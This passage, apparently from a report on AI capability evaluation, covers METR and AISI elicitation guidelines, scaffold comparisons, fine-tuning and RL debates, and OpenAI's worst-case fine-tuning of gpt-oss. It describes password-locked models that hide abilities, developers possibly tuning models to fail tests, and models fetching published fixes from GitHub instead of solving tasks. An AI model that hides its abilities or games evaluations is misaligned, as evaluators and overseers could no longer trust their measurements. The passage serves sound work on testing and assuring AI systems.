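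All this takes about two sentences. The reporter who tried a chatbot on the café's accounts might write: "We tested gpt-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, because small businesses can afford it. Our results do not apply to more expensive models."

The checklist is still unsettled. Its separate specification gives the version and the test date as the grounds for rejection, and the authors have not yet reconciled the two lists. There is a strong case for including the date, because without it they had to guess for most of their papers. Other checklists overlap with this one, such as the *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, which also asks for the version, the date of access, the number of runs and the exact prompts. Nobody has yet shown that VERSIO-AI changes what researchers test or conclude. The authors plan to repeat the audit in 2028.

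### The case for testing cheap or older models

Researchers often have good reasons not to test the best model. A large evaluation of a flagship model can cost thousands of dollars, which a research grant may not cover. Researchers may also lack access to the model. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, analysed 375 model releases in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* and noted that leading companies have sometimes released new models late in those places or not at all.

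The best reason to test a general-purpose model as it is sold is that people use it that way. If most patients ask a free chatbot about their symptoms, a doctor needs to know what it tells them. A school that has bought licences for a cheap model needs a test of that model. The breast ultrasound study recommends that hospitals consider freezing the version they use and testing again before they upgrade. For a hospital that does this, a two-year-old evaluation of the installed model may be more useful than last week's evaluation of its successor.

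Slow research only partly excuses testing an old model. In medicine, randomised trials tested models that were typically more than a year older than those in other study designs, after adjusting for publication date. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the trials had studied a model family that its developer no longer updates. Trials of families still in development used models about as current as those in other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the length of the trial, and suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the original.

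A test of a cheap or old model supports a claim about that product at the time of the test. The perforated-ulcer study limits its findings to the versions and access tier that the researchers used, and readers can rely on the findings within those limits. In Iacono's example, a report that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 stays true, but the claim that "large language models achieve 68%" may be out of date by the time it appears.

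If a free chatbot reliably works out the café's sales tax, a stronger model from the same company probably can too, though a careful buyer would still check. If the free chatbot fails, the owner has a good reason not to use it for her tax return, but she has learned little about the paid version.

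## Improving prompts, tools and scaffolds before testing

A product that fails a test may contain a model that can do the job. The easiest way to find out is to improve the prompts, tools and scaffold without changing the model's parameters. There is always another prompt to try, however, and this tuning can make the measurement unreliable. An evaluator who rewords the prompt until the chatbot gets one café's tax right may have found wording that works only for that café. Evaluators therefore usually divide the tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the system, and a test set, which they use only for the final measurement.

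METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, published guidelines for this work in March 2024, mainly for use in safety tests. It gives three reasons for not testing a model as it comes. A thief or an employee could modify the model. Users may find prompts that the testers missed. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR wants to estimate what the model could do after a moderate effort to improve its performance, without requiring evaluators to make all of that effort themselves.

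### METR's guidelines, step by step

Evaluators start with basic elicitation, which means giving the model the best scaffold available. The scaffold should at least let the model reason in steps, use a command line and see its output, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR also asks for some fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, which changes the model itself, though commercial models now come with most of that training done. A team with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best.

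Next, the evaluators run the model on the development set, read what went wrong and sort the failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and an easy fix for it works on nearly every task. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left.
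- A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR keeps the quotation marks because a better tool might still solve the problem, if someone took the trouble to build it.
- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but an agent that checks less will make more mistakes on other tasks.

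Bad habits are the hardest faults to classify as spurious or real. METR asks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the field could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps making it in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious fault, which a line in the prompt might fix. The fault is real if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a method will use.

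The evaluators then repair what they can and run the development set again. They stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes.

On the test set, evaluators may repair only spurious failures and any other kinds of failure they decided to patch while working on the development set. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. All other failures still count as failures. Outsiders can check the run records to see whether the evaluators followed these rules.

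Counting fixable failures, such as refusals, as successes may overstate a model's capability. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, refuses 15 and fails the other 45 because it can't do them. An evaluator who counts the refusals as successes reports a score of 55, although the model might have failed some of those 15 tasks had it tried. Overestimating capability is the more cautious error in a safety test, but it would favour the vendor in a test of a vendor's claim, so rerunning the refused tasks is better there.

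Overfitting means that the tuning suits the development tasks and little else. The clearest sign is a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, especially if the failures also look different. METR suggests also running a less heavily tuned agent on the test set, in case the tuning has lowered the score. Failure on even fairly easy tasks may be due to poor elicitation, while success on a very hard task may mean that a lucky guess was enough. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest that the task is ambiguous or the agent is unreliable. If the score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some tasks, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because fixing spurious failures should raise the score.

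At the end, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score, explain why, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They don't have to prove that no such way exists. METR suggests an optional check on the whole procedure, in which someone trains a model to act less capable than it is unless it sees a password, and the evaluators test whether their methods recover its full ability without the password.

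METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not run a full evaluation by this method or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups that respond to elicitation as it expected. It hoped that a small experienced team could do the work within a month. It acknowledged that the result can be too low if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a distinct failure, or too high if evaluators excuse real failures as spurious. METR's *Resources* page labels the guidelines version 0.1, and METR does not appear to have published a later version.

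Spurious failures occur in serious tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 records of its own test runs and found refusals and faulty tool use in some of them (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*).

### AISI's protocol

METR's guidelines are about which failures to repair. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its research teams, so that they run these experiments in the same way and can use each other's results. Before the main experiment, the researcher sets a baseline, chooses a type of analysis and runs a pilot study.

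Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much a new prompt or tool helped. Choosing the analysis in advance stops a researcher from searching the results for a flattering comparison. A pilot study, or small trial run, can expose a broken tool before the team spends its budget.

The checklist also requires researchers to allow for differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they test on, and to prevent leakage, where information from the test set gets into the tuning. In the café's case, leakage would occur if a worked example in the prompt came from one of the quarters used for testing.

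AISI's researchers report the techniques that didn't help as well as those that did, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. This also makes estimates of elicitation gains more accurate, because counting only successes would inflate the average. But AISI describes this sharing as internal, so outsiders may not see the failures.

The rest of the checklist relies more on judgement. Researchers look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats some of this advice as evolving norms, which seems right because it depends so much on the current models.

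### Early measurements of the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses gains on different benchmarks in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and models trained with more of it generally do better. Suppose a model scores 50% on its own and 60% with a new prompting method. If a model without the method would need five times as much training compute to reach 60%, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

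One example is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Some methods needed no further training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks, and putting solved examples in the prompt was worth more than a 26-fold increase on one set of language tests. An elaborate agent scaffold was worth more than a 10-fold increase on a programming test, but it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

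Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They based their estimates on published results, which often allowed only a lower bound, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A compute-equivalent gain of 20 on arithmetic is also less useful than 20 times the training compute, because more compute improves a model at many tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. AISI cites gains equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute when it explains why elicitation matters. Those multiples are a poor guide to current models, which already have some of the improvements built in, such as step-by-step reasoning.

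METR (2024) separated the gains from the developer's training from those an evaluator could add afterwards. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, from programming puzzles to server repairs. With a simple scaffold, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points, a 95% interval). With the same scaffold, OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30% (plus or minus 6).

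METR then added tools, reworked the prompts and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38% (plus or minus 6), but the increase could be due to chance. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds popular at the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold.

The experiment may exaggerate the developer's share, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also selected tasks partly because agents of about this level had some success on them, which could inflate every difference. But METR had only limited access to GPT-4 for fine-tuning, and expected that others could get better performance from the model.

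### Do better scaffolds still help?

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, get more out of a model than METR's own scaffolds do. People who doubt METR's more recent measurements often say they must, because so much engineering has gone into these products. For two models, METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time.

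METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. It had tested GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them before one is carried out. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To estimate the effect of chance, it resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons each time (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it probably did worse, although the difference is not statistically significant. METR also worried that Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens it had been allowed, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the horizon.

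The commercial scaffolds were at a disadvantage in METR's tests because they were designed to work with a human user, and the tests had none. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. Under METR's guidelines, behaviour that assumes a human helper counts as a spurious failure, which evaluators should fix. METR made only small changes to the scaffolds and thinks a few more might have helped moderately. The comparison is good evidence that the commercial scaffolds have no large advantage with these two models, but they could still have a modest one.

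*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much bigger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace registered his hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one in which the model wrote a complete plan that a fresh session then carried out. The design called for each combination of model and scaffold to attempt 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each. This made 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without an error.

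Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software could not handle. This ruined 314 runs, all using Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore reported the scores both with those runs counted as wrong and with them left out. The table gives the differences on the harder questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Best scaffold minus worst, ruined runs counted as wrong | Best scaffold minus worst, ruined runs left out | Planner-actor-rater minus plan-then-execute, ruined runs left out |
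|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 (12.0 to 28.7) | 26.2 (17.4 to 35.8) | 26.2 (16.8 to 35.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 (2.3 to 19.8) | 22.1 (12.6 to 33.2) | 3.5 (−4.3 to 11.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 (6.6 to 22.1) | 27.9 (21.3 to 35.7) | 1.3 (−3.5 to 6.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.7 (9.7 to 24.0) | 16.7 (9.7 to 24.0) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 (1.9 to 13.2) | 5.8 (1.9 to 13.2) | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

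Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, excluding the ruined runs, the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

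The 28-point figure for Opus leaves out the ruined runs, which probably makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are. The fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed the record of a long run, and long runs are more likely on hard questions. Counting the ruined runs as wrong is too harsh, so the true gap may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

A more serious problem is that ReAct had different tools. Starace ran it as the unmodified default in a public testing package, with no text editor and with a web browser where the other scaffolds had web search. The last column of the table compares the two scaffolds that had the same tools. The difference between them nearly disappears for Opus but stays at 26 points for Haiku. Among the Claude models, this comparison supports the prediction that Starace rejected. Gemini, also a strong model, still showed an 11-point difference,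 so ability alone doesn't explain the results.

An evaluator who tested Opus only with the default scaffold would have recorded a score at least 14 points lower than the same model reached with another scaffold, whether the loop or the tools caused the gap. Starace's conclusion holds in that practical sense, but his experiment gives little reason to think that Opus is unusually sensitive to how a scaffold organises its steps.

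The study has two other limitations. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may matter less when the model already plans on its own. Also, the difference between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so its interval may be entirely above zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's gap looks significant in the table, but when Starace compared its scaffolds two at a time, every interval included zero.

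### Changing the scaffold and changing nothing

If a score moves by four points when an evaluator changes the scaffold, it might have moved that much on a rerun with the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by also rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They used seven models and three programming scaffolds: Claude Code and OpenCode, which are full products, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

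On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold switched the outcome between pass and fail on 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as simply rerunning them. Changing the model switched 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points in favour of mini-SWE-agent to 1.2 in favour of Claude Code.

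There were exceptions. With a small Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. When the model's reply hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not, and OpenCode lost 33 attempts after such cut-offs. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

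Liu and Han had to remove web access to keep their test fair. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs. More tools usually bring a test result closer to the best a model can do, but here web access let the models look up the answer instead of using the ability being tested.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested models on other kinds of work and found far larger differences in scores. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 in the OpenHands scaffold and 19 in the PI scaffold. GPT-6 Astra completed 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Which model an evaluator ranked first would therefore depend on which scaffold they used. Each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so chance could easily explain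 Astra's difference of seven tasks, but Claude's difference of 17 is hard to explain that way.

Like METR, Li and colleagues found that a company's own scaffold was not reliably the best for its model. Opus 5 got its highest score in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and Astra never got its highest score in Codex. Spending more didn't reliably help either. Astra scored 60% in PI at $4.66 a task, but 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94 a task.

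Some of the swings came from problems visible in the run records. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hung could block the whole run, and 34 runs ended that way. Astra set its own limits on most commands and did well. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request with a required part missing. An evaluator who read the records could have fixed both problems, and METR's guidelines would have required this if the same fix worked for nearly every task.

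### Why the results differ

How well the original setup worked probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a shortened version of the same software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in a general-purpose scaffold and 68% in SWE-agent, which researchers built for repairing software. GPT-5's score rose from 12% to 46%. Liu and Han cite another programming test in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Gains this large come from replacing a setup that barely worked, whereas METR's February test and most of Liu and Han's comparisons compared one competent scaffold with another.

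*Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesises, but does not test, that success rises with scaffold complexity and then flattens out. The small difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent fits this hypothesis. Li and colleagues' results fit it less well, because PI, a lean scaffold, gave one leading model its best result and another its worst.

That contrast suggests that the model is also part of the explanation. A scaffold helps when it makes up for something the model does badly, such as setting time limits or finishing a long reply. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models and found that no scaffold was best for all ten. The share of tasks that GLM-5.3 completed in full varied by 13.5 points across scaffolds. Li and colleagues cite Harness-Bench for the finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold. Haiku's result in Starace's study fits this finding,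 but Opus 5, which is not a weak model, lost 17 tasks in PI.

The best scaffold also depends on the task. A command line is enough to fix most software bugs, so a scaffold with more tools adds little. GAIA questions require finding information on the web, so a good model can fail if its browser is poor. In Li and colleagues' results, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. Performance on ARC-AGI-3 depended on whether the scaffold let the model keep its reasoning from move to move, which a shorter task would hardly test.

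Results can also differ depending on which score researchers report. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on long AI research tasks, each in three scaffold settings. Across the settings, no model's best score from three attempts changed by more than 0.035, but Kimi's average score changed by 0.055. In this study, the scaffold affected consistency slightly more than best performance. Consistency matters when checking a claim about a product, while a claim about the most a model can do depends more on its best attempt.

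An evaluator who gets a low score can use a few extra runs to check whether the scaffold is to blame. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, and Liu and Han recommend repeating the original run unchanged. If the alternative changes the score much more than the repeat does, the original score partly reflected the scaffold. If neither changes it much, the evaluator has ruled out a weakness specific to the original scaffold, though the two scaffolds can share a fault. The evaluator can look for a shared fault in the records of the failed runs, where a hung command or a reply that stops mid-sentence is usually easy to recognise.

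## Fine-tuning the model for the task

Some obstacles are in the model's parameters, so no change of prompt or scaffold removes them. For example, a model trained to refuse a certain kind of request may keep refusing however the evaluator words the request. Fine-tuning can remove such obstacles because it changes the parameters.

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. Training software then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives each token of these answers a higher probability. For the café, a demonstration might be a quarter's sales records followed by an accountant's worked calculation of the tax.

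Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its answers, so it doesn't need good answers for the model to copy. The model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the software makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely. When the checker is an objective test, such as comparing a total with the correct figure, researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. An engineer working on the café's tax would need only the correct totals, not the steps used to calculate them. But the model has to get some totals right by itself, because otherwise the software has no successful attempts to reward.

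Evaluators regard fine-tuning as a stronger test than prompting because it fixes several faults that a prompt may leave in place. The model may refuse, answer in a format that the scoring software can't read, or answer without reasoning through a problem it could have solved. METR calls many of these spurious failures. Training tends to remove them because they don't resemble good demonstrations or earn rewards. Formatting alone can matter a great deal. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short run of RL on mathematics problems mainly taught models to format their answers properly.

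### Models with a hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of check that METR suggests, using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models performed like much weaker ones. The researchers knew each model's score with the password, so they could measure how much of that score each elicitation method recovered.

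The experiments covered four kinds of task: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. On the tasks with long written answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program. With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to the scores they reached with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code.

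The effects of training also spread further than the researchers expected. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored ability in the others, and training on either programming or mathematics largely restored both. This happened even when each area had its own password, although results on the multiple-choice questions varied by subject.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried RL, using only whether each answer was right or wrong as feedback. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

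*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, neither of which changes the model's parameters. Activation steering instead alters the signals inside a model while it runs. The researchers tested the methods on password-locked models and on a second kind that they had designed to resist elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. Combining methods seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever the evaluator has the access to do it.

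An evaluator who tried only prompts would therefore have reached the right conclusion on the multiple-choice test but the wrong one on the programming test. They could not have detected the mistake from the failed programming test alone.

These experiments may make fine-tuning look more dependable than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained most of their models to do the tasks well, so the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to recover. Ordinary models may also fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons than a missing password. In a small-scale check, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though they did eventually unlock.

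### Revealing an ability or creating one

A password-locked model has the ability by design, but when fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, explain why the two are hard to separate. Language models learn quickly, so the material an evaluator uses to draw out an ability can also teach it. They give the example of a model that can add but not multiply. If a prompt explains in detail how to multiply by repeated addition, the model will give correct products, but it is unclear whether it could multiply all along. The same doubt applies to fine-tuning, which can teach a model far more than a prompt can.

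One promising approach is to measure how little training a model needs to perform the task. If it needs very little, most of the ability must already have been there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) applied this idea by fine-tuning very few parameters and leaving the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Language models typically have billions of parameters, and 100 of them seem too few to store a substantial new skill.

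Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the training in bits of information. Before the model trains on each example, it predicts the answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of p, the example costs −log₂ p bits, so a coin-flip guess costs one bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The excess description length (EDL) is the total extra cost of the training examples compared with what the finished model would pay on new ones:

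EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a café item is taxable. A model that already knows the tax rules might guess on the first question, realise what the task is, and confidently get the rest right. Its EDL is about one bit. A model that has to learn the rules might have an average loss of half a bit on the first 4,000 questions before it masters the rules, which gives an EDL of about 2,000 bits. If someone had assigned the answers by tossing a coin, the loss would be one bit per question during and after training. The EDL would be zero, because there would be nothing general to learn.

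*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability. Some rules are simple enough to teach in a few bits, and Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule. Models also improve quickly at first by learning the answer format, which has little to do with the ability. EDL also depends on the training method, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model and data. The measure is most convincing when the ability is complicated and very little training is needed, as with a model that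 writes good programs after one demonstration.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have argued about the same question for RL with verifiable rewards, which developers use to train models to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the model will usually fail a single test, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

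The models did better after RL when given one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but left them unable to find some others.

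Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model that guesses often enough will get some answers right. To check, the researchers read the original model's working for its rarest correct answers on a set of grade-school problems. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

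Two later studies at least partly support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* took 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RL raised a model's first-attempt score from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also tested whether the model's internal signals distinguished sound reasoning from reasoning with a planted mistake, and found no clear improvement during training. They take the 256-attempt result as proof that the model had the knowledge before RL. The initial 94.5% does suggest this for most of the problems, but the 2.4-point rise is,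 if anything, evidence that RL added a little.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that a fall in the many-attempt score doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. RL software typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row is negligible. More training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it still makes the model favour its usual approaches and drop rarer ones. Most of the training is on problems like this, so the resulting losses can hide any gains on other problems.

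In their experiment, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. Some of the gains may be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second experiment is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

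Other papers claim more for RL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of artificial problems designed to require strategies the model did not have. After several stages of RL, the model solved all of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new abilities by improving the small steps a model can already do. Arithmetic shows how this could work. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 165 attempts. At 95% a step, it solves the problem about 60% of the time.

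That example also shows that the disagreement is partly about words. The model learned no new kind of step, but it went from almost never solving the problem to usually solving it. Whether this is a new ability or better reliability depends on whether an ability must appear in one attempt to count, or only once in 256. These methods also have a limit that doesn't depend on how we define ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a broad family of them can make no progress if the model never produces a correct answer.

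On balance, these studies suggest that RL mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do, with smaller gains in new abilities from long training or from training on problems the model could hardly ever solve before. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models and mathematics, so it is a weak guide to the much larger training runs behind commercial models.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, because its demonstrations can come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat the original at every number of attempts they tested. They conclude that this kind of training can add abilities. Success after extensive training on a stronger model's answers is therefore poor evidence about what the original model could do.

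### Which claims depend on the answer

Whether fine-tuning reveals or creates an ability matters most for a claim about the model as sold. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the reporter's chatbot model on 5,000 old tax returns, and it then gets every quarter right. The training may have revealed an ability the model already had, in which case a customer might get the same results with a better prompt. But if the training created the ability, the chatbot on sale still can't do the job, and the headline may have been right about it.

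With the ordinary user in mind, Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out abilities that need fine-tuning, which someone with access to the model's parameters could also exploit.

Whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or teaches a new one matters much less for a claim about what others could make the model do, since anyone who can download and retrain it ends up with the ability either way. However, Donoway and colleagues note that a hidden ability may take very little data and computing to bring out, so people with few resources could do it, while having to teach the ability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

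Better reliability alone can change the verdict on a claimed capability. If the model gets one tax total in 50 right, the café owner can't use it, because she doesn't know which one is right. A programmer with the same success rate can use automatic tests to find the one that works. Calling RL "only" a gain in reliability therefore makes sense for the programmer, but the café owner needs that gain before she can use the model.

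### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such models and train them further, and OpenAI cannot recall them. Other developers had assessed such releases by reporting how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

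Before releasing the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned separate versions for dangerous work in biology and in cybersecurity. It didn't release either version. OpenAI wanted to estimate the most that a skilled attacker could achieve with millions of dollars' worth of computing, assuming the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

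For the first question, the researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. For the second question, they compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned models scored below o3 overall. In biology, they matched or slightly outperformed the best open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after fine-tuning, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, ran further biology tests with OpenAI. In these tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, which is slightly less reassuring than the internal results.

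Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have badly underestimated what the model could do. In cybersecurity, the model had not been refusing, and fine-tuning made little difference. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in the relevant skills.

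Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so their comparison probably underestimates those models. This exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes it safer to conclude that the release added little risk. It doesn't strengthen the conclusion about High, which depends on whether OpenAI got close to the model's best performance and whether its judgement of o3 was right. The researchers list reasons why they may have fallen short of that performance, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

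### How fine-tuning can miss an ability

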